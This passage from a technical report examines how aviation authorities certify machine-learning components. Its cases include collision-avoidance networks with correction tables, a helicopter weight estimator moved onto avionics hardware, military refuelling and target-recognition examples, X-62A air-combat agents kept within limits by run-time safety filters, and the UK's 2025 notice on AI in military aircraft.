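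The researchers divided HCAS among 40 small networks and VCAS among nine. They trained each network to reproduce its part of the table, then ran it on every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. In operation, the program rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks for it in the table of corrections. If there is no entry, it uses the network. They used no separate test set because they wanted the networks to memorise a finite table, not to generalise.

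To keep the system small, the researchers compared three types of unit, networks of two to seven hidden layers, and layers of 25 to 200 units. The best designs had three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks correct without the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
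| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a workstation processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point by construction. Christensen and colleagues argue that this replaces the loose statistical bounds on generalisation with an error of exactly zero, and that it satisfies several of EASA's verification objectives regardless of the network's quality. The argument is convincing for a function with a complete table of right answers.

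The memory savings are less convincing. The study compares its results with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems. Plain tables with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both would be smaller than either safety net and give the same answers without a network. The researchers estimate that better encoding could reduce the VCAS table to 20 MiB. Networks may well save memory at full scale, with up to about 1.2 billion states in each part of the system, but nobody has yet built a safety net of that size.

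The guarantee also covers only the grid points. VCAS has 65 values for the altitude difference over a range of 16,000 feet, an average spacing of 250 feet, and rounding determines the advice for values between them. Damour and colleagues had earlier used formal tools to check continuous regions instead of points, but only for fixed speeds and a single moment in the encounter. Christensen and colleagues leave the extension to continuous inputs for later work.

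They also list robustness among the objectives that their method meets. That claim seems too strong, because agreement with the table does not show what happens when a sensor supplies a false altitude. If the original advice is wrong, the safety net will repeat it, so this design cannot replace an independent backup. It also cannot work for a camera, because nobody can list the right answer for every possible image.

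### Moving the trained model to the aircraft

In the second V of the W-shaped process, developers export the model to a neutral file format, turn it into source code, compile the code and run it on the aircraft's processor. Any of these steps can alter the results, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and two machines may add them in different orders and get different results.

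EASA asks developers to identify every conversion, set a tolerance for differences, and repeat the performance tests on the installed version. If they deliberately change the model's behaviour to make the model smaller, for example by removing weights, they have to go back to the first V and verify the changed model.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to set the tolerance. In their definition, an installed model preserves the semantics of the trained one if it still meets every performance requirement that the trained one met. It need not give identical answers. If ε is the largest difference between the two models' outputs, then

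average error when installed ≤ average error when trained + ε

Researchers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA applied this to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error was 0.053 on the model's output scale and the limit was 0.07, so the move could add at most 0.017. They repeated the calculation for seven other measures. The tightest limit was on R², the share of the variation in weight that the model explains. R² was 0.841 and the minimum was 0.83, which gave an ε of 0.008 by their formula.

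They then compared versions of the model on 4,288 examples. The 32-bit version ran on an avionics processor, and the others ran on a server to show the effect of lower numerical precision.

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
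| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| bfloat16, a shortened 32-bit format | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The tolerance of 0.008 looks too large. The formula behind it uses the model's bias, an average in which positive and negative errors cancel out, but in the worst case rounding makes every error bigger, whatever its sign. If the formula used the average absolute error instead, the limit would be about 0.003, and the 16-bit floating-point version would be borderline. The avionics version would still pass by a factor of several thousand.

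On a secret project, a military customer could withhold the correct answers from the team that installs the model, because this method requires only test inputs, the trained model's outputs and ε. But the comparison covers only the inputs that the team tries, and Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of the limit for later research.

### The helicopter weight estimator

The 2026 paper describes in detail how a newer version of the estimator goes through the second V. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so crews add up the empty weight, fuel, passengers and cargo, using cautious assumptions. The new model estimates the weight at take-off from 14 flight measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, which it receives twice a second in frames of 25 time steps. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and show when parts need replacing. Valot and colleagues assume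 DAL C and set testable requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Below 3% of maximum take-off weight | 1.9% |
| Variation explained (R²) | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Average error, with 99% confidence | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| Change in output when every input moves by the smallest step the format can represent | Below 0.001 | Met with 16-bit integers and 32-bit floating point |
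| Internal values exceed their number format | Never | Proved by interval bound propagation |
| Installed output compared with trained output | Identical to the last bit | Identical in eight of nine configurations |

The proof in the fifth row required a change to the network, a long short-term memory model that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Some of its internal values could originally grow without limit. The team replaced the functions responsible with clamps that keep each value between 0 and 1, which made the ranges provable and the calculation faster. The change also altered the model's behaviour, so the model might have needed further training to meet its accuracy requirement again.

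The configuration whose outputs did not match used an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. When the team set the compiler to avoid that instruction, the outputs matched exactly. A compiler setting can therefore determine whether test results from the training computer remain valid on the aircraft.

The case is persuasive on installation and weaker on robustness. Valot and colleagues use "robustness" for the absence of overflow and "stability" for the effect of rounding. A faulty speed sensor causes a far bigger disturbance than overflow or rounding. Single estimates can also be far off. In the 2025 version, the largest error was 0.55, about ten times the average. That may not matter much for planning maintenance, but a helicopter that is much heavier than its terrain warning system assumes will climb less well than the system predicts.

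Larger networks, such as those for cameras, often need special accelerator chips, and the usual tools for programming these chips are hard to certify. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) explain that the common compiler, TVM, makes so many transformations that engineers struggle to trace its output back to the original model. They wrote a simpler compiler that saves the result of each step for inspection. So far they have run one small image network, and only in simulators. Their accelerator takes 8-bit inputs and weights. The 2025 weight estimator failed to meet its tolerance at 12 bits, so moving such a model to this chip would probably mean retraining it.

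### Monitoring in service and retraining

Approval assumes that operating conditions will continue to match the ODD and the data. EASA therefore wants the applicant to decide before approval which data to record in service, what to measure, how often to evaluate it, and which thresholds should trigger an investigation. The organisation then updates the original safety analysis with what it learns. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a University of the Witwatersrand study based on a review of standards and expert interviews, finds that practical guidance for this phase is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. It proposes adding drift detection and oversight of retraining to existing certification processes, but its framework is conceptual and includes no trial.

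Data drift is a change in the inputs, as when helicopters move to a hotter and higher base. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input. For instance, new rotor blades might let a helicopter lift more weight with the same engine power. Operators can detect data drift by comparing recorded inputs with the training data. To detect concept drift, they generally need the right answers, and if the helicopter has no weight sensor, someone has to weigh the aircraft or carefully add up its load to get them.

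Counting failures is too slow a way to detect that a rare failure has become more frequent. If a component fails on average once in 100,000 hours, a military fleet that flies 15,000 hours a year would average 0.15 failures a year. If the failure rate doubled, the average would rise to 0.3, and several years could still pass without a failure. Operators therefore have to watch for earlier signs, such as near misses or more frequent disagreements between the model and its monitor.

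Developers can retrain a model on new data to fix a problem that monitoring reveals. However, retraining may change every weight, so a model that improves in dusty conditions may get worse in clear air. In conventional software, programmers can often correct one line and show which functions it affects. Robustness proofs and generalisation tests of the old model do not apply to the retrained one. A safety net would also need a new table of corrections, because the new networks would make different mistakes.

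EASA offers some relief when an approved model stays the same and its surroundings change:

| Change | Example | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Approval for another airport | Needed for differences in the ODD |
| Application | An aircraft detector that now has to find drones | Needed |
| Development software | A newer version of the training framework | Not expected |
| Aircraft computer | A new processor | Not expected |

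In transfer learning, developers retrain an existing model for a related task. Nearly all the learning assurance objectives then apply again, from data collection to tests of the installed version.

The weight estimator shows how developers can reduce the repetition. Valot and colleagues store the trained weights in a data file separate from the program, with a checksum to detect corruption. They also limit the size of the weights and design the program to work safely with any weights within that limit. After retraining, they can keep the approved code if the new weights are within the limit, but they still have to measure accuracy and stability again and show that the new data is good enough.

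Separating the weights saves software work, but much of the work in an update is training and testing. Christensen and colleagues needed 269 hours to train the VCAS networks on one workstation. An air force that wanted weekly updates in wartime would need more computers to finish the training in time, and would still have to verify each new version before the aircraft could use it.

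## The civil process applied to refuelling, target recognition and air combat

Most steps of the W-shaped process concern data, models and computers, so a military programme could try to follow it unchanged. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, 2025) follows the process, using the seventh draft of ED-324/ARP6983, for two hypothetical networks, one that locates aircraft waiting to refuel in the air and one that recognises military targets from a drone.

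Both cases are hypothetical examples, and the authors report no measured results. They also leave out information security, ethics and human factors. All three work for Airbus Defence and Space, whose parent company supplies one of the chairs of EUROCAE's working group, and they thank the committee in their acknowledgements. They were always likely to conclude that the draft standard suits military use, so the details of the two cases are more informative than that conclusion.

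### From a cloudy sky to a set of test images

A tanker can pass fuel through a boom, a rigid tube that an operator steers into a socket on the receiving aircraft. Airbus has certified an automatic boom. In the invented case, a neural network improves the automatic boom by finding the receiving aircraft in the tanker's camera images and drawing a box around it. According to the safety assessment, a failure would have minor effects at most, so the constituent gets development assurance level (DAL) D. The table follows one requirement through the process.

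| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Operate under clear and cloudy skies |
| Constituent requirement | Operate in four lighting conditions: cloudy morning, sunny morning, cloudy afternoon and sunny afternoon |
| Data rule | Each condition makes up 25 per cent of the training, validation and main test sets |
| Labelling rules | Record the lighting condition of every image, and determine it from the image's average brightness |
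| Test | Measure performance on unseen images, then run simulated scenarios that match the operational design domain (ODD) |

The chain resembles the one for the landing-gear warning, but it ends in images instead of code. An assessor can find out why a quarter of the images show cloudy mornings by tracing that proportion back to what the customer wanted.

It also shows how a requirement can change as it is passed down from the system level. A clear night satisfies the system requirement but is outside the four lighting conditions. Tankers do refuel aircraft at night with infrared cameras, according to *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich. If the network is only for daytime use, the system requirement should be limited to daytime.

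The labelling rule is also weak because it relies on brightness. A sunny morning and a sunny afternoon can be equally bright, and a pale background can brighten an image in any weather. The time on the recording would be a better guide to the time of day. Equal shares of each condition make the data complete but not representative, so developers would have to weight the results.

Another rule assigns each image to only one data set. Some of the images are frames from flight-test videos, so this rule has the same loophole as EASA's, which is that neighbouring frames can go into different sets.

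The performance requirement uses mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors. It rewards a network for finding aircraft and penalises false detections. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, reaches a set threshold. Developers average the score over ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a tenth of its width has an overlap of about 0.82 and passes seven of the ten. De Cacqueray and colleagues leave the minimum score as a placeholder and don't derive it from the safety requirement. Pai's method for the taxiing warning was meant to provide that derivation.

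One robustness requirement needs more work before anyone could test it. The network has to be robust when the boom partly "or entirely" hides the receiver, but no network can find a completely hidden aircraft in a single image. Developers would have to decide whether the system should then hold the last known position or warn the operator that it can no longer detect the receiver.

### Whether the refuelling network belongs at level D

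Capdevila Llompart had studied a similar system in her thesis, applying EASA's guidance instead of the industry standard. In that version, one network finds the receiver and a second locates key points on it, such as the wingtips. Conventional software uses these points to calculate where the fuel socket is, then gives the operator directions to steer the boom left, right, up or down.

She lists ten failure conditions and rates nine of them as minor, mostly because the operator can align the boom by eye. She rates the tenth, wrong guidance that looks right, as major because the boom could hit the receiver. She attributes this failure to the guidance software, which she assigns level C, and assigns level D to the part containing the networks.

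That division is doubtful because the guidance will be wrong if the second network puts a wingtip in the wrong place, even when the conventional software works perfectly. Her list includes missed and false detections, but not misplaced key points on a correctly detected aircraft. She also notes that guidance will be wrong if the network mistakes one type of aircraft for another. Unless an independent check catches these errors, the networks can cause the major failure and should be at level C.

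Capdevila Llompart argues that the networks could pass certification under DO-178C with few changes, because level D does not require developers to trace low-level requirements. The argument does not apply at level C. The 2025 paper also assigns level D but does not list the failure conditions behind that choice. Its network supports an automatic boom, so an undetected position error might be more dangerous than in a system that only advises an operator.

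### The decoy requirement and its percentages

In the second case, a reconnaissance drone carries an infrared sensor. The network marks vehicles, infrastructure and weapon systems in the sensor's images and gives each a class and a confidence score. A human operator decides what to do with the information.

One system requirement is that the network must be "robust against decoys which mimic real targets". De Cacqueray and colleagues turn it into three data rules:

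- Decoys appear in 10 per cent of the images in the training, validation and main test sets.
- Decoys appear in 40 per cent of the images in the robustness test set.
- The record for each image states whether it contains a decoy.

Developers then measure performance on both kinds of test set and try to fool the network with adversarial examples.

The higher share of decoys in the robustness set makes sense. A network that accepted every decoy as real but made no other mistakes would get 90 per cent of the images right in the main test, which might look acceptable, but only 60 per cent in the robustness test.

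However, the rules do not limit how many decoys the network may accept as real. They also count images rather than designs, so 400 pictures of the same inflatable tank would satisfy the 40 per cent rule in a set of 1,000. If the network correctly rejected all 20 new designs in a test, the developers could be 95 per cent confident only that it accepts fewer than about 14 per cent of such designs. This bound holds only if the 20 were a random sample of the designs the enemy will use, but an enemy will prefer designs that fool the network.

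The number of decoys in the field also determines how far an operator can trust the network. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of real tanks and mistakes 20 per cent of decoys for tanks. If one in ten tank-like objects is a decoy, about 2 per cent of the tanks it reports are decoys. If the enemy puts out three decoys for every tank, about 39 per cent of the tanks the same network reports are decoys.

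The case also lists the operating environments inconsistently. The system has to work in deserts, mountains, cities, coastal areas and forests, but the constituent's requirement lists snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities, each making up 20 per cent of the data. Developers who followed the data rules exactly would therefore deliver a network that nobody had tested in a desert. The process includes a review that compares the two sets of requirements, which should catch the omission. The mistake is minor in an illustration, but in a real programme it could easily go unnoticed if the people who wrote the requirements also reviewed them.

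### Why a wrongly identified target has no safety effect

The safety assessment assigns target recognition level E, the lowest, because the civil scale measures only harm from unsafe flight. The drone flies just as safely if the network mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. DO-178C sets no objectives for level E software once the authority has confirmed the level.

The table compares this with other functions that the 2025 paper and the thesis classify. The last column adds harms that their classifications leave out.

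| Learned function | Effect of a mistake on safe flight | Classification | Military harm left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating an aircraft for refuelling | Operator has to align the boom by eye | Level D | The aircraft leaves without fuel |
| Recognising targets from a drone | None | Level E | An attack on the wrong vehicle, or a missed launcher |
| Warning of a missile | None | Not safety-critical | The missile destroys the aircraft |
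| Releasing flares | Flares could damage the aircraft | Safety-critical | The flares come too late |

The missile warning shows the problem most clearly. Capdevila Llompart treats a missed missile as a danger to the mission and an unnecessary flare as a danger to the aircraft. This follows the logic of civil certification, which does not account for enemy fire, but a crew would surely consider the missed missile the more serious mistake.

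Military programmes deal with mission performance separately, through qualification. In the thesis, certification shows that an aircraft is safe to fly, and qualification shows that it can do what the contract specifies. The missile warner on the Airbus A400M transport aircraft, which uses a neural network to classify infrared images, went through both. Its developers had the software assessed under DO-178 without any special treatment of the learned part. Demonstrating its performance against the contract then involved further training on particular types of missile.

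The A400M example shows that a system can be tested even when its safety level is low. But the customer has to know what to ask for, and if the contract specifies only a detection rate, the customer will not learn whether the data was sound. Military safety standards do not solve this either. According to the thesis, the US standard MIL-STD-882E accepts a catastrophic failure about ten times as often as civil rules do. Target recognition stays at level E even with this looser limit.

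### Using the process anyway

De Cacqueray and colleagues recommend following the W-shaped process for target recognition even though its safety level does not require it. They argue that this would make the system more available and effective, which both matter for the mission.

The recommendation is sensible but incomplete. Under the civil guidance, the assurance level determines how many objectives apply and which of them need independent checks, so a manufacturer that volunteers to follow the process at level E can choose how much of it to do. An independent reviewer would find an error like the missing desert, but level E does not require independent review.

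An air force could close this gap by grading each function twice, once for safe flight and once for the mission. Target recognition might then be level E for airworthiness but have to meet the level C learning assurance objectives, because a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians. The customer could write those objectives into the contract and appoint its own assessor. Civil authorities have no reason to develop the second scale, so the military would have to decide what counts as a severe mission failure.

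### Secret operating conditions

Developers can define an accurate ODD only if the customer tells them where, when and how it will use the aircraft. De Cacqueray and colleagues point out that a military customer may be unable to share these details. If so, the developers work from an incomplete ODD, collect the wrong data and test against the wrong requirements. Secrecy can also leave them with too few real images.

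The refuelling case covers flights over sea and desert. If the air force secretly plans to refuel over Arctic ice, the developers can meet every objective and produce a full set of records for a network developed without any images of ice. A civil assessor could not discover the problem from those records.

The thesis found no significant difficulty with the data for refuelling, because an air force can photograph its own aircraft. But the 2025 paper, which the thesis's author wrote with two others, finds that the existing real images do not cover the ODD. The later view seems more realistic, because an air force may have thousands of pictures of its F-16s but none that combine the right light, angle and terrain.

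De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest that the customer help train the network and that developers generate synthetic images. The thesis also proposes federated learning, in which each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own secret data and shares only the weight changes, which a central server combines. This protects the images, but an assessor cannot easily check data that never leaves its owner, and somebody still has to know the true operating conditions to write the ODD.

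A customer could also keep a secret test set and report only the score. The customer would then find out if a network failed over ice and would not have to disclose the plan. However, the developers would not know why it had failed, and after several attempts they could start to fit the network to the hidden test. The finished ODD is also sensitive, because an enemy could use its list of the conditions in which a network works to infer where it may not.

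### An enemy who changes the conditions

In war, unlike in civil aviation, operating conditions change partly in response to the model. De Cacqueray and colleagues mention decoys and infrared jammers, which disrupt the images. They recommend robustness tests, synthetic examples of new tactics, and adversarial training, in which developers train the network on inputs chosen to fool it.

These methods help against tricks that the developers can imagine. They do less to fix the statistical argument for generalisation, because an enemy can repeat any decoy that works. A military authority could reasonably treat test results as valid for a limited period and require new tests when intelligence services report a new countermeasure.

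### Updates that cannot wait for approval

The third proposed remedy is to update the network continually. De Cacqueray and colleagues see two ways to do this. Developers can retrain the model on the ground and certify or qualify it again, or the model can learn in operation, which the draft standard does not cover. They expect military updates to be more frequent than civil ones and say the standard may need to change to allow for them.

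A rough calculation shows why the speed of updates matters. Suppose the enemy introduces a new decoy every eight weeks. If an air force needs two weeks to collect images and retrain, test and approve its network, the network is up to date 75 per cent of the time. If the air force needs eight weeks or more, the network is never up to date.

Rapid updates conflict with the advice to follow the whole process. At level E, a new version of the target recogniser needs little or no airworthiness approval if it cannot affect the flight controls, so an air force could install it quickly. Every learning assurance objective the air force adds voluntarily makes each update slower. De Cacqueray and colleagues recommend both the full process and rapid updates but do not discuss the trade-off. One compromise would be to approve the training pipeline, the software and a fixed set of regression tests in advance,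 then check only the new data and results for each update. Valot and colleagues' separation of the weights from the program would make this easier.

### Proposals for a military supplement

Capdevila Llompart concludes that the civil guidelines are "necessary but not sufficient". Some of the gaps she lists are outside the scope of the 2025 paper, such as the laws of armed conflict and the role of mission operators, who are neither pilots nor passengers. To fill the gaps, she proposes a NATO standardisation agreement that would sort equipment into general avionics, mission systems and weapon systems. General avionics would follow civil practice, while mission and weapon systems would have extra requirements.

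This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because it keeps the civil guidance where it works. But she tested only part of EASA's guidance, on a system that nobody had built. She chose refuelling partly because it was safety-critical and passed over target recognition because it was not, so the thesis provides the least evidence about the functions for which the civil scale works worst.

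*Particularities of Certifying Artificial Intelligence in Military Aviation* (2024), by Monzon Diaz and Capdevila Llompart, appeared between the thesis and the 2025 paper. According to de Cacqueray and colleagues, it examined what is distinctive about military certification across all of EASA's building blocks, whereas they looked only at AI assurance. Monzon Diaz, who works for Airbus, supervised the thesis, co-wrote the 2024 paper and reviewed the 2025 one. The agreement among the three works therefore shows how one group's thinking developed, and is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

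In *Enhancing Safety in Military Aviation* (2025), Delgado-Aguilera Jurado, Ortolá Plaza and colleagues at the Technical University of Madrid propose a method for building a single certification standard for AI in air combat. They start with a draft that combines military airworthiness rules, civil aviation standards and EASA's concept paper. They then compare other documents with the draft one at a time, noting overlaps, contradictions and gaps.

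The researchers find that existing standards mainly cover supervised learning in systems with low criticality and little autonomy, which are very different from air combat systems. Their published example compares the draft with a general report on trustworthy AI from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, and shows that the draft did not cover model updates or overreliance on a system. The gap on model updates supports the concern about updates in the Airbus paper. But the method can find only issues that an existing document already mentions, and the researchers did not apply the draft to an aircraft.

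### Air-combat agents and the limits of a test set

Dogfighting is the most common task in research on machine learning for air combat, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). The US defence research agency DARPA invited eight companies to build dogfighting agents for a simulated tournament, the AlphaDogfight Trials. In August 2020 an agent beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulation. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then put agents on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, which flew several sorties against simulated opponents. In May 2024 one of these agents flew the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

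Developers usually train air combat agents by reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 excludes. This training doesn't use labelled images, so a rule such as "25 per cent cloudy mornings" has no direct equivalent. Developers could instead specify a mix of starting positions, aircraft types and opponents for the simulator.

A more basic statistical problem is that an air-combat agent's turns and its opponent's responses change what the agent sees next, whereas a runway detector's output does not affect which runway appears in the next image. Each whole engagement therefore counts as one sample, and the result applies only to opponents like those in the test. If developers retrain the agent, it will fly differently and get into different situations, so the old test data will no longer represent what it meets.

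To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent comes dangerously close to the other aircraft in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements, developers would need about 3,000 engagements without such an event. That would take roughly 900 flights at three or four engagements per flight. Simulation can provide that many engagements, but they count as evidence only if the simulated aircraft and opponents behave like real ones.

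### How test teams keep the X-62A safe

The published safety work on the X-62A does not try to prove that a learned agent is correct. It limits what the agent can do to the aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out such precautions for a planned test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another:

- A human pilot flies the aircraft into and out of the test range.
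- A safety pilot watches throughout and can take over at any time.
- The aircraft stays between a minimum and a maximum altitude and flies only in good visibility.
- The team plans every scenario beforehand and runs it in simulation first.

A run-time assurance system adds automatic protection. It checks each command before the aircraft carries it out and changes any command that would break a safety limit. One way to build it uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

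rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant that sets how quickly the aircraft may approach the limit. If *h* is the height above a minimum altitude and α is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 100 feet above, it may descend at only 10. Near the limit, the filter gradually takes away the agent's freedom to dive.

A fighter cannot change its descent rate instantly. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) therefore describes filters that predict where a backup manoeuvre would take the aircraft and intervene while that manoeuvre can still keep it safe. The researchers put a filter around a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulation of the X-62A. The filter prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside a permitted area, but they had to tune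 its settings so that it respected all the limits.

A related filter, called Guardrails, flew on the real aircraft in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Because the pilot was human, the tests did not show how the filter would perform with an AI pilot, which might push against the limits in ways that a human would not. Even if the 14 test points were a random sample, passing them all would rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent. Most of the confidence in the filter therefore has to come from its mathematics, which is only as reliable as the underlying model of the aircraft.

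This approach is similar to EASA's safety risk mitigation, which seems the most useful part of the civil framework for air combat because it works regardless of how developers trained the agent.

### Where the X-62A stands now

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what the X-62A flights had left out: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air-to-air combat. The X-62A has since used a real sensor in flight. In August, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that AI agents had flown 27 intercepts in eight flights, using data from an infrared search and track pod. The target was a T-38 jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*).

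The US Air Force Test Pilot School ran two test programmes on the X-62 VISTA in parallel, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the aircraft followed the AI's commands within limits set by the user, which fits the earlier safety practice. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded at the first attempt, they would support only the claim that the failure rate for similar targets is below about 11 per cent.

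The work is also spreading to other aircraft. In July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16, one of a group that the Air Force had converted under a programme called VENOM. A human supervises the agent during the flights, which are part of DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme. Under that programme, DARPA plans to study combat between several aircraft when information is incomplete and conditions are changing.

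These precautions suit a test range much better than a war. An uncrewed fighter has no safety pilot on board, the enemy does not follow a plan, and the weather may be bad. A run-time filter can still stop the aircraft from hitting the ground or a wingman, but its limits may need to change during a fight. Capdevila Llompart argues that a manoeuvre that slightly exceeds the normal flight limits may be better than being hit by a missile. An enemy who knew that an aircraft would never fly below a certain height could also hide below that height. A military authority would have to decide which limits an agent may break, when, and with whose approval, and the civil guidance has no equivalent decision to copy.

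## How European, British and American military authorities use the civil guidance

Military airworthiness authorities were adapting civil aviation rules well before they had to deal with machine learning. *Harmonising and standardising military airworthiness in Europe* (Pittini and Kourousis, 2024) reports that the UK's design code, Defence Standard 00-970, now contains many of EASA's requirements for large aeroplanes. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) also lists DO-178C, the civil software standard, among the frameworks it uses. An air force can adopt the civil guidance on machine learning in the same way.

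### How a civil rule becomes a military one

In 2008 the European Defence Agency (EDA), which helps EU governments cooperate on defence, set up a forum of national military airworthiness authorities. The forum adapted EASA's rules into the European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs). EMAR 21, on certifying designs, corresponds to EASA's Part 21, and EMAR 145, on maintenance organisations, to Part 145. The EMARs have no legal force of their own, so each state chooses what to adopt. Germany translated them into national rules called DEMARs. The UK adopted three but rejected the two on licensing and training maintenance staff because it expected little benefit.

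The requirements state what an applicant must show, and a companion text suggests how. Under the German Military Aviation Authority's *AMC and GM to DEMAR 21* (2024), an applicant who uses a listed means of compliance can expect a favourable decision. The authority judges other methods case by case. The German text follows the civil one so closely that it keeps a provision on ETOPS, the airline rules for twin-engined aircraft that fly far from a diversion airport. It also has charts for deciding how quickly to fix an unsafe military aircraft.

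Military authorities usually borrow civil guidance by citing a text, tailoring it and then agreeing the details for one project. Suppose a military transport carried the runway detector from earlier examples. The authority could start from Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, replace the ethics assessment with its own legal review, and add tests against painted decoys. The manufacturer would propose how to meet the remaining objectives, and they would record what they agreed in a document that applies only to that aircraft.

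A more permanent route is the forum's document EMAD 20, which harmonises military use of AMC-20, a collection of EASA's means of compliance (Simmons, 2026, *A Common Language for Military Airworthiness*). EASA accepts DO-178C in AMC-20. If EASA also accepts ED-324/ARP6983 there, European military authorities will be able to adopt that standard through EMAD 20.

Sometimes the civil authority does part of the work itself. According to an annex to the EDA's work on trustworthy AI, the manufacturer of an aircraft with both civil and military roles usually obtains a civil certificate first. The national military authority then recognises that certificate and issues a military one that includes it. EASA certified the A400M transport in a version without weapons, and Pittini and Kourousis report that few questions of security clearance arose. They expect a fighter to be completely different because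 the assessors would need classified data. EASA could therefore examine the training data for a learned component on a transport, but a military authority would probably have to use its own staff to assess such a component on a fighter.

### The UK notice of October 2025

The most direct use of the civil machine learning guidance is in the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, a five-page notice dated 10 October 2025. It covers AI in safety-related systems that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It gives guidance but creates no new rules.

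Like EASA, the MAA starts from the problem that a learned model lacks low-level requirements. The resulting risks are hard to quantify, and the MAA says it cannot yet prescribe a solution without relying on protection elsewhere in the design. It wants the safety case, the overall argument that the aircraft is safe, to state how uncertain any risk estimate is.

For a certified aircraft, the applicant should therefore raise a Military Certification Review Item (MCRI), the military counterpart of the document EASA uses to settle novel issues. The MAA has to agree to the approach it sets out. To help applicants write one, the notice lists four sources:

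- EASA's AI roadmap and Issue 2 of its concept paper
- The draft of ED-324/ARP6983
- AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety argument around a learned component
- Objectives for autonomous systems from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group

The MAA does not rank these sources or say which of EASA's objectives apply, so two applicants could start from different lists of objectives. The notice gives firmer advice on how to design early applications.

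| MAA's recommendation | Closest civil position | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Use the most suitable training method, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality data sets | The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 covers only supervised learning | The MAA does not exclude other methods |
| Keep the model fixed after training | EASA considers learning in flight incompatible with current certification | The MAA warns of "significant certification challenges" but sets no ban |
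| Use the model only within a defined operational design domain (ODD) | EASA requires an ODD for each constituent | The MAA gives no method for writing one |
| Limit the system's behaviour with conventionally developed monitors | EASA allows extra protection to make up for some gaps in assurance | The MAA also recommends monitors as a way to make the model less critical |

The last difference matters most to a designer. The MAA encourages designers to use the architecture to make the learned component less critical, whereas it is unclear whether EASA would accept even a separate monitor as a reason to lower the component's assurance level. If a function is at DAL B and a simple monitor can catch the learned component's dangerous mistakes, a British applicant has good grounds to propose a lower level for that component. The notice also has no equivalent of the civil ceiling at level C. An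 applicant could propose a learned component at level B, but would have to persuade the MAA without an agreed standard.

Where AI replaces equipment or a person, the MAA suggests that it may be enough for performance to be "globally at least equivalent" to what came before. This gives applicants a practical target, but a system can meet it on average while being dangerously worse in some conditions. Suppose that one obstacle in ten appears in fog, and that the old method misses 1 per cent of obstacles in clear air and 3 per cent in fog, or 1.2 per cent overall. A network that misses 0.5 per cent in clear air and 7 per cent in fog would pass, because it misses 1.15 per cent overall, even though it is more than twice as bad in fog. If a war forced the squadron to fly in fog half the time, the network would miss 3.75 per cent of obstacles, compared with 2 per cent for the old method. An MCRI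 could prevent this by setting a separate target for each condition.

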